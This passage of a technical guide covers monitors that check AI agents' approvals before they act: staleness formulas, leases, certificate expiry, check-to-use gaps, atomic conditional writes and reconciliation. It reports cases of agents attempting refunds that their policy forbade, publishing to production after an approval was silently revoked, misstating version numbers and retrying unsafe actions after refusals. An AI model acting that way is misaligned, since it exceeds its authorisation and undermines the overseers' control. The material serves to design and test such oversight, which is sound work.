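This example uses *r* = 0.05, which gives approvals an average life of 20 days, and *c* = 0.9. These values and the costs below are invented, and a team would need to replace them with its own. Of 1,000 approvals, about 705 are still in force after a week and 295 have ended. The log records 265 of those endings and misses 30, so the monitor lists 735 approvals, of which 30 (4%) are stale. After 30 days it lists about 301, of which 78 (26%) are stale.

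| Time since last evidence | No endings logged | 90% logged | 99% logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 7 days | 30% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 30 days | 78% | 26% | 3% |
| 90 days | 99% | 90% | 47% |

Even when the log records 99% of endings, nearly half the approvals on the monitor's list after 90 days have already ended. Only about 11 of the original 1,000 are still in force, and the list also includes 10 whose endings the log missed.

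### When to ask again

Whether a 4% chance is too high depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that wrongly allowing a deployment is a loss of 50 and that asking about an approval that is still in force is a loss of 1. If *p* is the chance that the approval is stale, the expected loss is 50*p* for going ahead without asking and 1 - *p* for asking. Asking is better when 50*p* > 1 - *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51, about 2%.

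Putting that threshold into the formula and solving for *t* gives the time after which the monitor should ask:

```
t = (1/r) * ln(1 + 1/(50*(1 - c)))
```

With no logging this is 9.5 hours, with 90% logging it is about 3.6 days, and with 99% logging it is 22 days, so better logging greatly reduces the number of questions. When the time runs out, the monitor can wait to ask until the agent next tries to use the approval.

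The same weighting gives a very different result for a hold. If ignoring a hold still in force is 50 times as bad as blocking a permitted deployment, the monitor should drop the hold without asking only when the chance that it has ended is above 50/51, or 98%. If holds end at the same rate as approvals and there is no logging, the chance takes 79 days to reach that level. Most holds probably end much sooner than approvals, but even if they lasted one day on average, the monitor would have to wait about four days.

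For A17, the manager's withdrawals never reach the log, so the 9.5-hour limit applies and runs out at 18:30. When the agent deploys at 16:00, the approval is seven hours old and has a 1.4% chance of being stale under the model. The monitor would therefore let the deployment through, although the manager withdrew A17 an hour earlier. The threshold keeps the average harm from wrong deployments and needless questions low, but some mistakes still get through. The monitor would ask at 16:00 only if the team rated a wrong deployment as at least 68 times as harmful as a needless question.

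### When endings don't come at a constant rate

The model spreads withdrawals evenly over day and night, but managers mostly withdraw approvals while they are at work. If all of a day's risk fell between 09:00 and 17:00, A17 would have been exposed to seven-eighths of it by 16:00. The chance that it was stale would then be 4.3%, and the monitor would ask about any deployment after about 12:10, which reverses the verdict in the release example.

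Approvals may also differ in how long people mean them to last. The next table compares three patterns, all with an average life of 20 days and an assumed logging rate of 90%. In the mixed pattern, half the approvals are for short jobs and last 2 days on average, while the other half are standing permissions that last 38.

| Pattern of endings | Stale after 7 days | Stale after 30 days | Ask after |
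|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4% | 26% | 3.6 days |
| Half short, half long | 12% | 25% | 18 hours |
| All end at exactly 20 days | 0% | 100% | 20 days |

An average lifetime is therefore not enough to set the limit. The formula for staleness still works for any of these patterns if x is the share of approvals still in force at age *t*. A team can measure that share from the approval service's past records instead of estimating a rate. The measurement must include approvals that haven't ended yet, because leaving them out would make lifetimes look too short. With the costs above, the monitor should check whether an approval is still in force once the share falls below 83% if the log records 90% of endings, or below 98% if it records none.

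A constant rate also implies that an approval someone has just confirmed will last as long, on average, as a new one, whatever its age. In the mixed pattern, an older approval that has just been confirmed will last longer on average than a new one. An approval still in force after 10 days is almost certainly a standing permission, so the monitor can wait 6.6 days before checking again, compared with 18 hours for a new approval. Recording job approvals and standing permissions separately gives most of this benefit from the start.

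The model also assumes that the log is equally likely to miss any ending. If the log feed instead works perfectly nine days in ten and records nothing on the tenth, it still records 90% of endings on average, but the 9.5-hour limit applies during the outage.

### Leases

A lease is a grant or belief that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a program with a 10-second lease. If it needs the program again after 5 seconds, it uses its own copy without checking with the server. After 10 seconds it has to check, and the server renews the lease and sends a new version if there is one.

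Before changing a file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder, and each one that approves discards its copy. If the server can't reach a leaseholder, it waits until that leaseholder's lease runs out. A crashed workstation can delay a change by a few seconds, but no workstation uses an old copy after the change.

Gray and Cheriton compare leases with the Andrew file system, whose designers had tried both extremes. The prototype checked with the server whenever a program opened a file, and the checks overloaded the server as the system grew. The later version kept each copy until the server reported a change, which is the "persist" default. When communication failed, a computer could keep using old data, so the designers added a check every ten minutes. Gray and Cheriton calculated that for unshared files, a 10-second lease would need a tenth of the prototype's checking traffic.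 Total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire.

A lease saves questions through repeated use. With *R* uses per unit of time and a lease of length *t*, one question covers about 1 + *Rt* uses. If an agent runs a project's tests 30 times an hour, one question with a one-hour lease covers about 31 runs. A17 covers a single deployment, so a lease would save no questions, and the monitor might as well ask when the agent deploys.

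Gray and Cheriton also tested their assumption of steady, random file use against a recorded trace. Use in the trace came in bursts, and short leases performed better than the model predicted. A release team can test the formula the same way, by replaying past approvals and comparing the number that were stale with the number it predicts.

In Gray and Cheriton's system, the server doesn't change a file during a lease unless the leaseholder agrees. An approval with an expiry date usually has no such guarantee, since the manager can withdraw A17 at any time. It is more like an entry in the Domain Name System, which Gray and Cheriton mention as a contrast. A name server states how long others may keep its data, but the data can change in the meantime. Expiry of this kind limits how long a fluent can be stale but doesn't prevent staleness. To provide the stronger guarantee, the approval service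 would have to delay each withdrawal until the monitor confirmed it or the lease ran out, and a manager who has just found a fault in the release won't want to wait.

**Clock error.** Leases depend on clocks, and only some clock errors are dangerous. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may change a file while a workstation still trusts its copy. A slow clock on the workstation has the same effect. The opposite errors only make the workstation renew too early, which adds traffic. Gray and Cheriton therefore shorten the lease at the receiving end:

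```
usable time = granted time - delivery time - allowance for clock error
```

A monitor should subtract the allowance for clock error from a permission's expiry time. It should add the allowance to a hold's expiry time, because ending a hold early is the dangerous mistake. If the monitor's and service's clocks show different times but run at nearly the same speed, the service can send a duration such as "four hours" instead of an end time. The monitor can then count from when it sent its request, which is never later than when the service granted the permission.

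A leaseholder can renew when it next needs the file or shortly before the lease runs out. Renewing early avoids a delay but creates more traffic, because even an idle workstation keeps renewing. Early renewal of an approval can also extend a fluent that is about to become stale. Suppose A17 has a four-hour lease and the monitor asks the manager to renew it two-thirds of the way through. The manager agrees at 11:40 and again at 14:20, which extends A17 to 18:20, and then withdraws the approval at 15:00. The monitor misses the withdrawal and passes the deployment at 16:00. If the monitor renewed only on demand, A17 would lapse at 13:00, and the manager would refuse when the monitor asked at 16:00.

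Very short leases make early renewal safe again. For widely shared files, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server renew every lease with one regular message to all workstations. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next message and waits for the lease to expire. An approval service could similarly send a list of current approvals every 10 minutes, each valid for 15 minutes. A17 would drop off the list at 15:00 and lapse by 15:15, without a withdrawal event. If a message were lost, the monitor might treat a valid approval as expired, which is the safer error for a permission.

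Zhu and Wang describe a similar arrangement in which a credential stays valid only while a controller keeps sending a regular signal, called a heartbeat. This limits how long an agent can act after losing contact with its controller. But an expiry, like a revocation, ends only that credential, not the tokens or jobs created with it.

### A 24-hour consent rule

The export rule that Kekatos and colleagues ran in MonPoly uses the "lapse" default, so consent was valid at 12 hours old, had expired by 48 hours, and was valid again once renewed. Under a second rule, which sets an 8-hour limit on authorisations to run a command, an authorisation was valid at 6 hours and had expired by 40.

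Their invented building log shows how letting a state lapse after a set time can cause errors. The rule allows a compressor to start only if someone opened a damper in the previous three hours. MonPoly reported a violation when the compressor started four hours after the damper opened. The rule doesn't check whether the damper has closed, so MonPoly would report the same violation if the damper were still open.

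A builder who copies the consent rule should check its time limit and how timestamps are rounded. Kekatos and colleagues describe the consent as less than 24 hours old, but the interval `[0,24]` also accepts consent exactly 24 hours old. Their log counts time in whole hours, and rounding real timestamps down to the hour would extend the limit further. Consent at 09:00 and an export at 09:59 the next day would count as 24 hours apart, so the export would pass almost an hour late.

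The timestamps must also be real clock times. For rules without a time window, Kekatos and colleagues could number the events in order and drop the irrelevant ones. In a rule with a time window, that numbering would make `[0,24]` mean "within the last 24 events".

### How the web moved from revocation to expiry

Browser developers have long faced the same choice. Browsers use certificates to verify that a cryptographic key belongs to a website. A certificate authority (CA) checks that the applicant controls the site's name, then issues a certificate with an expiry date. The match between key and name is a fluent, and it can end early if someone steals the key or the name changes hands. The CA can then revoke the certificate, which corresponds to logging a terminating event.

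The browser still has to learn about the revocation. It could ask the CA's status service about each certificate, but browsers usually treated the certificate as good if no answer arrived. Engineers call this a soft fail, and it is the "persist" default. ImperialViolet (2012), a security blog, compared it to a seat belt that works 99% of the time and snaps in a crash. Someone who can intercept a user's traffic and impersonate a site can usually block the status check too, and a browser that soft-fails then accepts the revoked certificate.

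The problem became urgent in 2014, when the Heartbleed bug in the encryption software OpenSSL led to many certificate revocations. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) argued that users gained no security by turning the checks on. Certificates typically lasted several years at the time. According to Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, no major browser refused the connection by default when the status service didn't answer. However, a browser that had earlier downloaded a revocation list over a network it could trust would still reject the certificates on it.

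Refusing every connection when the check got no answer would have been safer against attackers, but an outage at a CA could then have made all its customers' sites unreachable. Checking every time was also slow. ImperialViolet put the median successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second.

The industry has since turned to expiry. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records a vote by certificate issuers and browser makers to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages. All four browser makers and 25 issuers voted in favour, with 5 abstentions and no votes against. The ballot's reasoning is close to the staleness formula. A certificate is correct when the CA issues it, and the chance that it no longer matches reality grows with time. Revocation depends on several parties acting promptly, which they often fail to do, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very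 reliably.

CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* set these limits:

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The ballot also reduces how long a CA can reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls the name, from 398 days to 10. Without this, a CA could keep renewing a certificate based on an old check. Under the old limits, the check behind a certificate could be up to 796 days old when the certificate expired, and under the final ones it can be at most 57. Similarly, if a program renews approval A17 without asking the manager, the new expiry date shows only that the program is still running.

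Some certificates already expire much sooner. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, made certificates that last 160 hours generally available. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) presents them as a way to rely less on revocation. According to Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features*, they are so short-lived that they don't need to contain any revocation information. A thief can still use a stolen key until the certificate expires, which happens within a week of its being issued.

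A state with an expiry date may still need to end earlier. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* states that the company intends Chrome to stop trusting CA keys that use ECDSA P-256, a cryptographic method, from 15 March 2027. Certificates that depend on those keys would stop working in Chrome that day, even if their expiry dates are later. A monitor that read only the expiry date would continue to list them as valid.

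### What short terms cost

If nobody renews a lease in time, work stops even though nothing is wrong. Help Net Security's *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (2026) reports a DigiCert survey in which 34% of companies had had an outage because a certificate expired. Nearly one in four respondents put the cost of their worst certificate incident above $250,000. DigiCert is a certificate authority that promotes automated renewal, so it has an interest in these figures, but the problem is real.

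Automation reduces the work of frequent renewal. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that the organisation first chose a 90-day lifetime because it was short enough to encourage automatic renewal and long enough for people to renew by hand. Automation is now common, so the default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days in 2028. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) advises renewing after about two-thirds of the lifetime and setting up alerts for failed renewals. With a 64-day certificate, that leaves about three weeks to fix a failure.

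An agent whose permission lapses halfway through a job can do more damage than one that never started. If it is moving records between two databases, stopping at the expiry time may leave some records in both and others in neither. The monitor should check before the job starts that the permission will last long enough, and the team should decide in advance whether an interrupted job finishes or undoes its changes. Blocking can also do harm when the agent is restoring a service after a failed release, because it prolongs the outage. The costs of 50 and 1 would then be wrong, and the team should set a longer limit for that action.

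People can't renew approvals as reliably as software renews certificates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Some avoid the prompts by turning off permission checks.

Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest this is common. Users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more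 prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a release manager would. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% within the same study is a reason not to ask often.

The asking threshold can account for this. If a person catches only a fraction *q* of stale approvals, asking prevents an expected loss of 50*qp* instead of 50*p*, so the monitor should ask only when *p* is above 1/(1 + 50*q*). With *q* = 0.136, taken from the experiment for illustration, the threshold rises from 2% to 13%. With 90% logging, the monitor should then wait 18 days before asking, instead of 3.6. When people answer carelessly, the monitor should therefore ask less often, which leaves more stale approvals in place.

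People may answer more carefully when they are asked fewer, better questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more mistakes than single commands, but they are also easier to judge because they show what the commands are for. A question about A17 could likewise include the release name and the fact that the task closed at 13:00.

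The monitor can answer many questions without asking a person. Only the manager knows whether A17 was meant to outlast the task, but the monitor can check the approval service to see whether someone has withdrawn it, and can do so often without burdening anyone. If the penalty for a query to the service is 0.01 instead of 1, and its answer is always right, the waiting time with no logging falls from 9.5 hours to about 6 minutes. For an agent that deploys a few times a day, that means querying the service before every deployment.

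## Checking the real environment at the moment of action

A monitor that queries the system of record each time it applies a rule doesn't have to track whether a fact still holds. In the release example, a query to the credential service at 13:00 would show that K3 was gone. Queries at 16:00 would show that the manager had withdrawn A17 and that an engineer had lifted H2. The monitor would reach the right verdict in all three cases, even with no record of how or when the states ended. But it needs read access to each service, and it has to run alongside the agent, because a query made the next day would show the state at that time.

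### State queries in Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a program that checks each tool call an agent proposes before the call runs. Its rules can refer to earlier calls in the trace, and they can also read the tools' current data through an expression written `state()`. One rule, for an online shop, covers a policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card:

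```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The two bars mean "or", and `payment_method_same` is a read-only query that the tool's developer supplies. When the agent proposes a refund, Agent-C does the following:

1. It takes the order number and payment method from the proposed call.
2. It runs the query on the shop's data, which returns true if the customer paid for that order with that method.
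3. It adds the call and the query's answer to the end of the trace. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then checks whether the longer trace can still satisfy every rule.
4. If it can, the call runs. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. The trace may not show how the customer paid, so a rule about earlier calls might not be enough to decide whether the refund is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund even though the policy in its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

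A state query checks only the conditions written into it, and the second half of the rule is looser than the policy. It checks that the payment method's name contains "gift_card" but not that the card exists or belongs to the customer.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent kept every rule, and the share in which it kept every rule and also completed the task.

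| Model and tasks | Kept the rules, alone | Kept the rules, with Agent-C | Completed, alone | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
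| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since Agent-C blocks any call that breaks the rules it is scored on. The completion figures are more informative because they show that blocking bad calls helped the agents finish more tasks. With Qwen3-32B, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data. That is reasonable for a simulated shop, but in the release example a cleanup job, an engineer and a manager all make changes. A query still reveals any change made before it, but not those made between the query and the moment the action takes effect. In Agent-C, the solver runs during that interval and could take up to two minutes in the tests.

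### The gap between check and use

If the monitor reads A17 as live one second before 15:00 and the deployment takes effect one second after, the deployment is unapproved even though the reading was correct. Security engineers call this fault time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). There is still little research on this problem in agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by their main subject and found only two on TOCTOU.

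Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built the first benchmark of it for language-model agents, TOCTOU-Bench. They kept the 66 AgentDojo tasks that involve at least two tool calls and no planted instructions. By hand, they labelled 56 of these as vulnerable, because an early call reads something that a later call assumes hasn't changed. They then tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage risky sequences cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
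- **Automatic detection** of risky pairs of calls found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans. It relied on the tools' descriptions alone, without the user's request.
- **Fusing two calls into one tool** cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the tasks that used Slack.

With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. If each task ran once, the number of vulnerable runs fell from about eight to five, so that result depends on very few cases. The shorter gap is a more reliable result, but another process can still make a change within 0.08 seconds.

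Agents that operate web browsers have the same problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten of them on pages that changed while the agent was planning. In one task, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the click. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. The researchers' remedy is to monitor the page during planning and cancel the action if anything relevant has changed. The page can still change unnoticed in a gap of around a hundred milliseconds, because an outside program cannot freeze a browser page while it checks and clicks.

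### Putting the check inside the write

To close the gap completely, the service that makes the change has to check the facts in the same indivisible step. Engineers call such a step atomic, meaning that no other change can come between its parts. Suppose the deployment service keeps each release and its approval in one database row. It could then use a conditional write:

```
UPDATE releases
SET    status = 'deployed'
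WHERE  id = 'R5'
  AND  approval_id = 'A17'
  AND  approval_status = 'live'
```

If the manager's withdrawal reaches the row first, the condition fails and nothing changes. If the deployment reaches it first, A17 was still live at that point.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of check on a real PostgreSQL database, using sixteen operations such as deleting a file or granting a role. They forced another process to make a change at the worst moment for each kind of check. Some changes, such as revoking an approval, made the action unsafe, while others, such as adding an audit note to the same record, were harmless.

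| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Call to an outside authorisation service, then conditional write | 9.1% | 0% |
| Write only if the record's version is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the required conditions hold | 0% | 0% |

A separate check caught none of the harmful changes that came between the check and the write, so it was no better than no check in those cases. When changes came at random times, it led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66% with no check. A last-moment query is therefore worth having where the service offers nothing better. The random timing may understate the risk, though, since a manager may withdraw approval because they notice a deployment starting.

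Version numbers are simpler to check than conditions, but they cause many needless refusals. They also have to come from the software that runs the agent. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and that number sometimes matched the version after the harmful change.

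A condition that depends on another table needs more care. In one test, a file could be deleted only if a second table listed no references to it. Checking that table as part of the deletion failed whenever another process was in the middle of adding a reference. The check worked only when both processes had to lock the same row first. The lock raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

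### Five kinds of evidence

An approval that is still in force isn't always enough to justify an action. Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization requires up to five kinds of evidence, all valid at the commit point. The grant and the binding are always required, and the service's policy determines which of the others an action needs.

| Evidence | What the service checks | Example for A17 |
|---|---|---|
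| Grant | The approval is live and covers this exact action | The approval service lists A17 as live for this release |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The build is the one the manager reviewed |
| Dependency | Any work that had to come first is finished | The tests have finished |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The release, target and settings are the same |
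| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrived is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

The evidence for each fact must come from the service that owns that fact, and the agent can't issue or alter it. Requiring a binding guards against faults like those in the twelve security advisories where the approval never covered the action.

All the evidence must also belong to one complete justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a support ticket that an agent is trying to update. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for version 8 but later revokes that approval. Approval 3 is never revoked.

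| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approval live? | Yes | No |
| Is the ticket still at the version it was given for? | No | Yes |

A service that checks each kind of evidence separately first looks for a live approval and finds approval 3. It then looks for a statement that matches the ticket's current version and finds the one issued with approval 4. Both facts are genuine and current, so the update goes ahead, although no live approval covers version 8. The mistake is in the order of two logical phrases:

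```
correct:  there is one justification in which every condition holds
wrong:    for every condition, there is some justification in which it holds
```

To prevent this, each issuer labels its evidence with the justification it belongs to, and the service rejects evidence with mixed labels. In a test with LangChain's approval feature, the service's evidence checker rejected a mixed pair of approvals, but the write went through when Santos-Grueiro removed the label check. Such mixtures have appeared only in constructed cases, so nobody knows how often they occur in practice.

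The same rule avoids needless refusals. If the manager withdraws A17 but a deputy has separately approved the same deployment, the deputy's approval is enough, provided the rest of its evidence is valid.

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that every action the service accepts under this scheme has a complete justification when it is accepted. The proof assumes that every protected action goes through the service, that the check and the write happen as a single atomic step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact.

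### The OpenHands publication test

The coding runs in which models published software after a silent revocation tested this scheme. The agents worked in OpenHands on two past bugs in the Python library Requests. A release service held both the approvals and the code repository. In the protected runs, the service checked the approval in the same Git operation that updated the production version. The agents had instructions to publish to a staging area, which had its own approval, if production approval was gone.

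The table combines the runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with twelve runs in each row.

| Approval for production | Did the service check it? | Published to production | Published to staging only | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid throughout | Yes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Revoked silently | Yes | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revoked visibly | Yes | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Revoked silently | No | 12, all unauthorised | 0 | 0 |

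The check blocked no authorised publication, and a refusal rarely ended the work when the agent had a permitted alternative. Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they hit errors or limits first, so their runs are little evidence on either point.

### When another service holds the approval

If the approval service and the deployment service have separate databases, one write can't check both. The deployment service could query the approval service just before it acts, but the manager might withdraw A17 between the answer and the deployment. That gap accounts for the 9.1% of unsafe writes in Zheng and colleagues' comparison.

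Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permit that works once:

1. The approval service confirms that the justification is complete and issues a reservation. It names the exact action, the version of the resource, an expiry time and a number that no other reservation has.
2. The deployment service checks the reservation against the request and its own clock.
3. In one atomic step, it carries out the action and marks the number as used.

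The reservation stays valid if the manager withdraws A17 after the approval service has issued it. The expiry time limits how long this can last. Suppose the reservation lasts for τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time:

```
true time of issue      >=  issuer's clock reading - ε
true time of last use   <=  issuer's clock reading + τ + ε
longest possible delay   =  τ + 2ε
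```

With a lifetime of 10 seconds and clocks accurate to half a second, the limit is 11 seconds. If the approval service issued the reservation 5 seconds before the manager withdrew A17 at 15:00, the deployment could still go out until 15:00:06. A team that can't accept this needs reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a transaction that covers both services.

Shortening the lifetime tightens the limit, but too short a lifetime blocks valid work. In one test, sixteen workers shared a single client process, and almost every reservation with a 100-millisecond lifetime expired before use because the median delay was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and around 96% of requests succeeded with the same lifetime. When sixteen requests targeted the same record, only one could succeed regardless of the lifetime, because the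 first write changed the record's version and the other requests still named the old one.

Checking, issuing and using a reservation took a median of 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose evidence checker, CommitGate, added less than 1 millisecond on average compared with an authorisation program that used the same reservations. These delays won't noticeably slow an agent that spends minutes preparing a deployment.

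### When the answer is itself out of date

A query to the system of record can return old data. Many services answer from a cache, a saved copy refreshed from time to time, or from a replica, a second database that receives changes after a delay. Zheng and colleagues tested a conditional write that took its policy information from a cache. The check was atomic with the write, but it still accepted revoked permissions because the cache hadn't yet received the revocation.

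Old data also affects what an agent does after a refusal. When four small models were told only that a record's version had changed and were shown old data from a replica, they tried the unsafe action again in 48% of cases. With current data, they did so in 27%. When the notice also included which condition had failed, they did so in 1.6%. A service that refuses an action should therefore return the data it checked and the reason for the refusal.

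*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019) describes Google's authorisation system, which stores and evaluates access lists for products such as Drive and YouTube and handles delayed copies on a very large scale. ByteByteGo's *How Google Manages Trillions of Authorizations with Zanzibar* explains one danger, the "new enemy" problem. A document's owner removes a reader's access and then adds confidential text. If the server checking access has an old copy of the access list, the removed reader can see the new text.

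Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie. When an application saves new content, Zanzibar returns a zookie containing a timestamp, and the application stores it with the content. When someone later asks to see the content, the application sends the zookie back, and Zanzibar uses permission data at least as recent as that timestamp. Because the removal came before the new text, the decision takes the removal into account.

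A zookie guarantees data at least as recent as the content, but not necessarily current data. If the release team built its software at 14:30 and stored a zookie then, a check at 16:00 would include every withdrawal up to 14:30 but might miss the one at 15:00. For approvals that someone can withdraw at any time, the monitor should request the newest data, even if the answer takes longer. The builder can test this by withdrawing a test approval and querying the service repeatedly until the answer changes.

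A slow check can be out of date by the time it finishes, especially when a language model does the checking. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this in five simulated self-adjusting systems, such as a sensor network that must keep packet loss at or below 10%. They estimated how long an approval would stay valid by dividing the distance to the limit by the size of recent changes. If packet loss is 6% and has lately moved by about 1 percentage point per step, the approval should last about four steps.

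Without this limit, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given had become wrong eight steps later, depending on the system. With it, the range was 0% to 1.8%. Some of the improvement may come from blocking more actions. The method suits quantities that change gradually, but it wouldn't help with A17, because a withdrawal takes effect all at once.

### When the service doesn't answer

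If the approval service is down at 16:00, the monitor has to block the deployment or let it through without evidence. Commit-time authorization blocks it. CommitGate reports missing evidence separately from outdated evidence, and a monitor should do the same, because missing evidence calls for a repair and outdated evidence calls for a new approval. Santos-Grueiro didn't test the scheme during an outage of the approval service.

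As with lapsed approvals, blocking can prolong an incident. Suppose the fault that led to hold H2 also takes down the incident system. If the monitor treats an unanswered query as a hold in force, it blocks the deployment that would fix the fault. The team should decide beforehand which actions, such as returning to the previous version, may go ahead without an answer, and who can authorise an exception. A separately approved alternative, like the staging area in the OpenHands runs, also gives the agent something it is allowed to do.

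A single-use reservation also makes it safe to retry a deployment that timed out, because the service rejects a number it has already marked as used. This works only if the service keeps its list of used numbers through a crash.

### Facts that no service holds

Some rules depend on facts that aren't in any database. The approval service can report that A17 is live, but not whether the deployment still serves the purpose the manager had in mind. Similarly, the τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit agreement for some actions. The shop's data doesn't include this agreement, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed` to record it in the trace. The rule can check that the agent called the tool, but the agent might have called it after misreading the customer.

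The best remedy is to turn such a fact into one that a service can report. PORTICO's closure rules do this, and limiting A17 to one deployment would do the same. The limit has to be part of the approval itself, because commit-time authorization doesn't use up an approval unless the policy makes the approval single-use. Otherwise, A17 could justify a second deployment. Where no event or count can represent the purpose, the monitor has to ask the manager or report the fact as unknown.

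A service also won't check a condition that isn't specified. Zheng and colleagues ran five further tests in which the write's conditions omitted the deciding fact. In one, a role change went ahead after its approval had expired, because the write checked only that the approval was marked "approved". The unsafe write succeeded in every trial of all five tests. The inventory of endings for A17, K3 and H2 is therefore still useful to a team that queries the environment directly, because it lists the conditions that each query needs to cover.

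## Reconciling the monitor's state at intervals and correcting past verdicts

A check at the moment of action works for rules about that action, but some rules depend on what was true between actions. The release team's cleanup rule forbids any live credential when the task closes, and another rule might limit every credential to 90 minutes. The agent may be idle at both deadlines, so no tool call would prompt a query. A later audit can't always rely on a query either. If someone asks next week whether approval A17 was in force at 14:00, the approval service may return only A17's current status.

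These rules require the monitor to keep a record of each state over time, and that record will contain stale fluents. Reconciliation means comparing the monitor's fluents with the system of record at intervals and correcting the differences. Each correction may also change verdicts the monitor has already given.

### Reacting to changes or comparing states

A program can keep up with another system by handling each change as it arrives, or by reading the whole state and comparing it with what it expected. Engineers call the first approach edge-based and the second level-based. Kubebuilder's guide for Kubernetes developers, *What is a Controller*, traces the terms to hardware interrupts. If an edge-based program misses a change, it stays wrong until a later change happens to correct it, whereas a level-based program corrects itself at the next reading.

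Kubernetes controllers use the level-based approach. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which turns equipment on or off to bring the room closer to the chosen temperature. Events only prompt a controller to run. According to Kubernetes' *Resources + Controllers Overview*, the controller then reads the state of the system to find out what changed. A controller that misses three events and receives the fourth can therefore still act on the current state.

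A monitor can copy only part of this design. A controller changes the cluster to match a desired state, whereas a monitor should change only its own record. If K3 is in the record but not in the credential service, the monitor should end the fluent without changing the service. A controller can ignore states that began and ended between readings, but a monitor's rules may be about those states.

*Verification and Testing of Cloud Infrastructure Systems* (Sun, 2025) defines a correct controller as one that eventually makes the cluster match the desired state, provided the desired state stops changing. A monitor whose record always eventually catches up with the actual state would meet the equivalent standard, but it could still give wrong verdicts before the record catches up.

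Most monitors should therefore use both approaches, taking exact times from events and using snapshots to catch whatever the events missed. NVIDIA's *Reliable State Handling* describes a similar combination in software that manages data-centre machines. Other components can request an immediate run for a machine, but a request that arrives during a run can get lost. The software also runs on a regular schedule, so it gets to the machine anyway.

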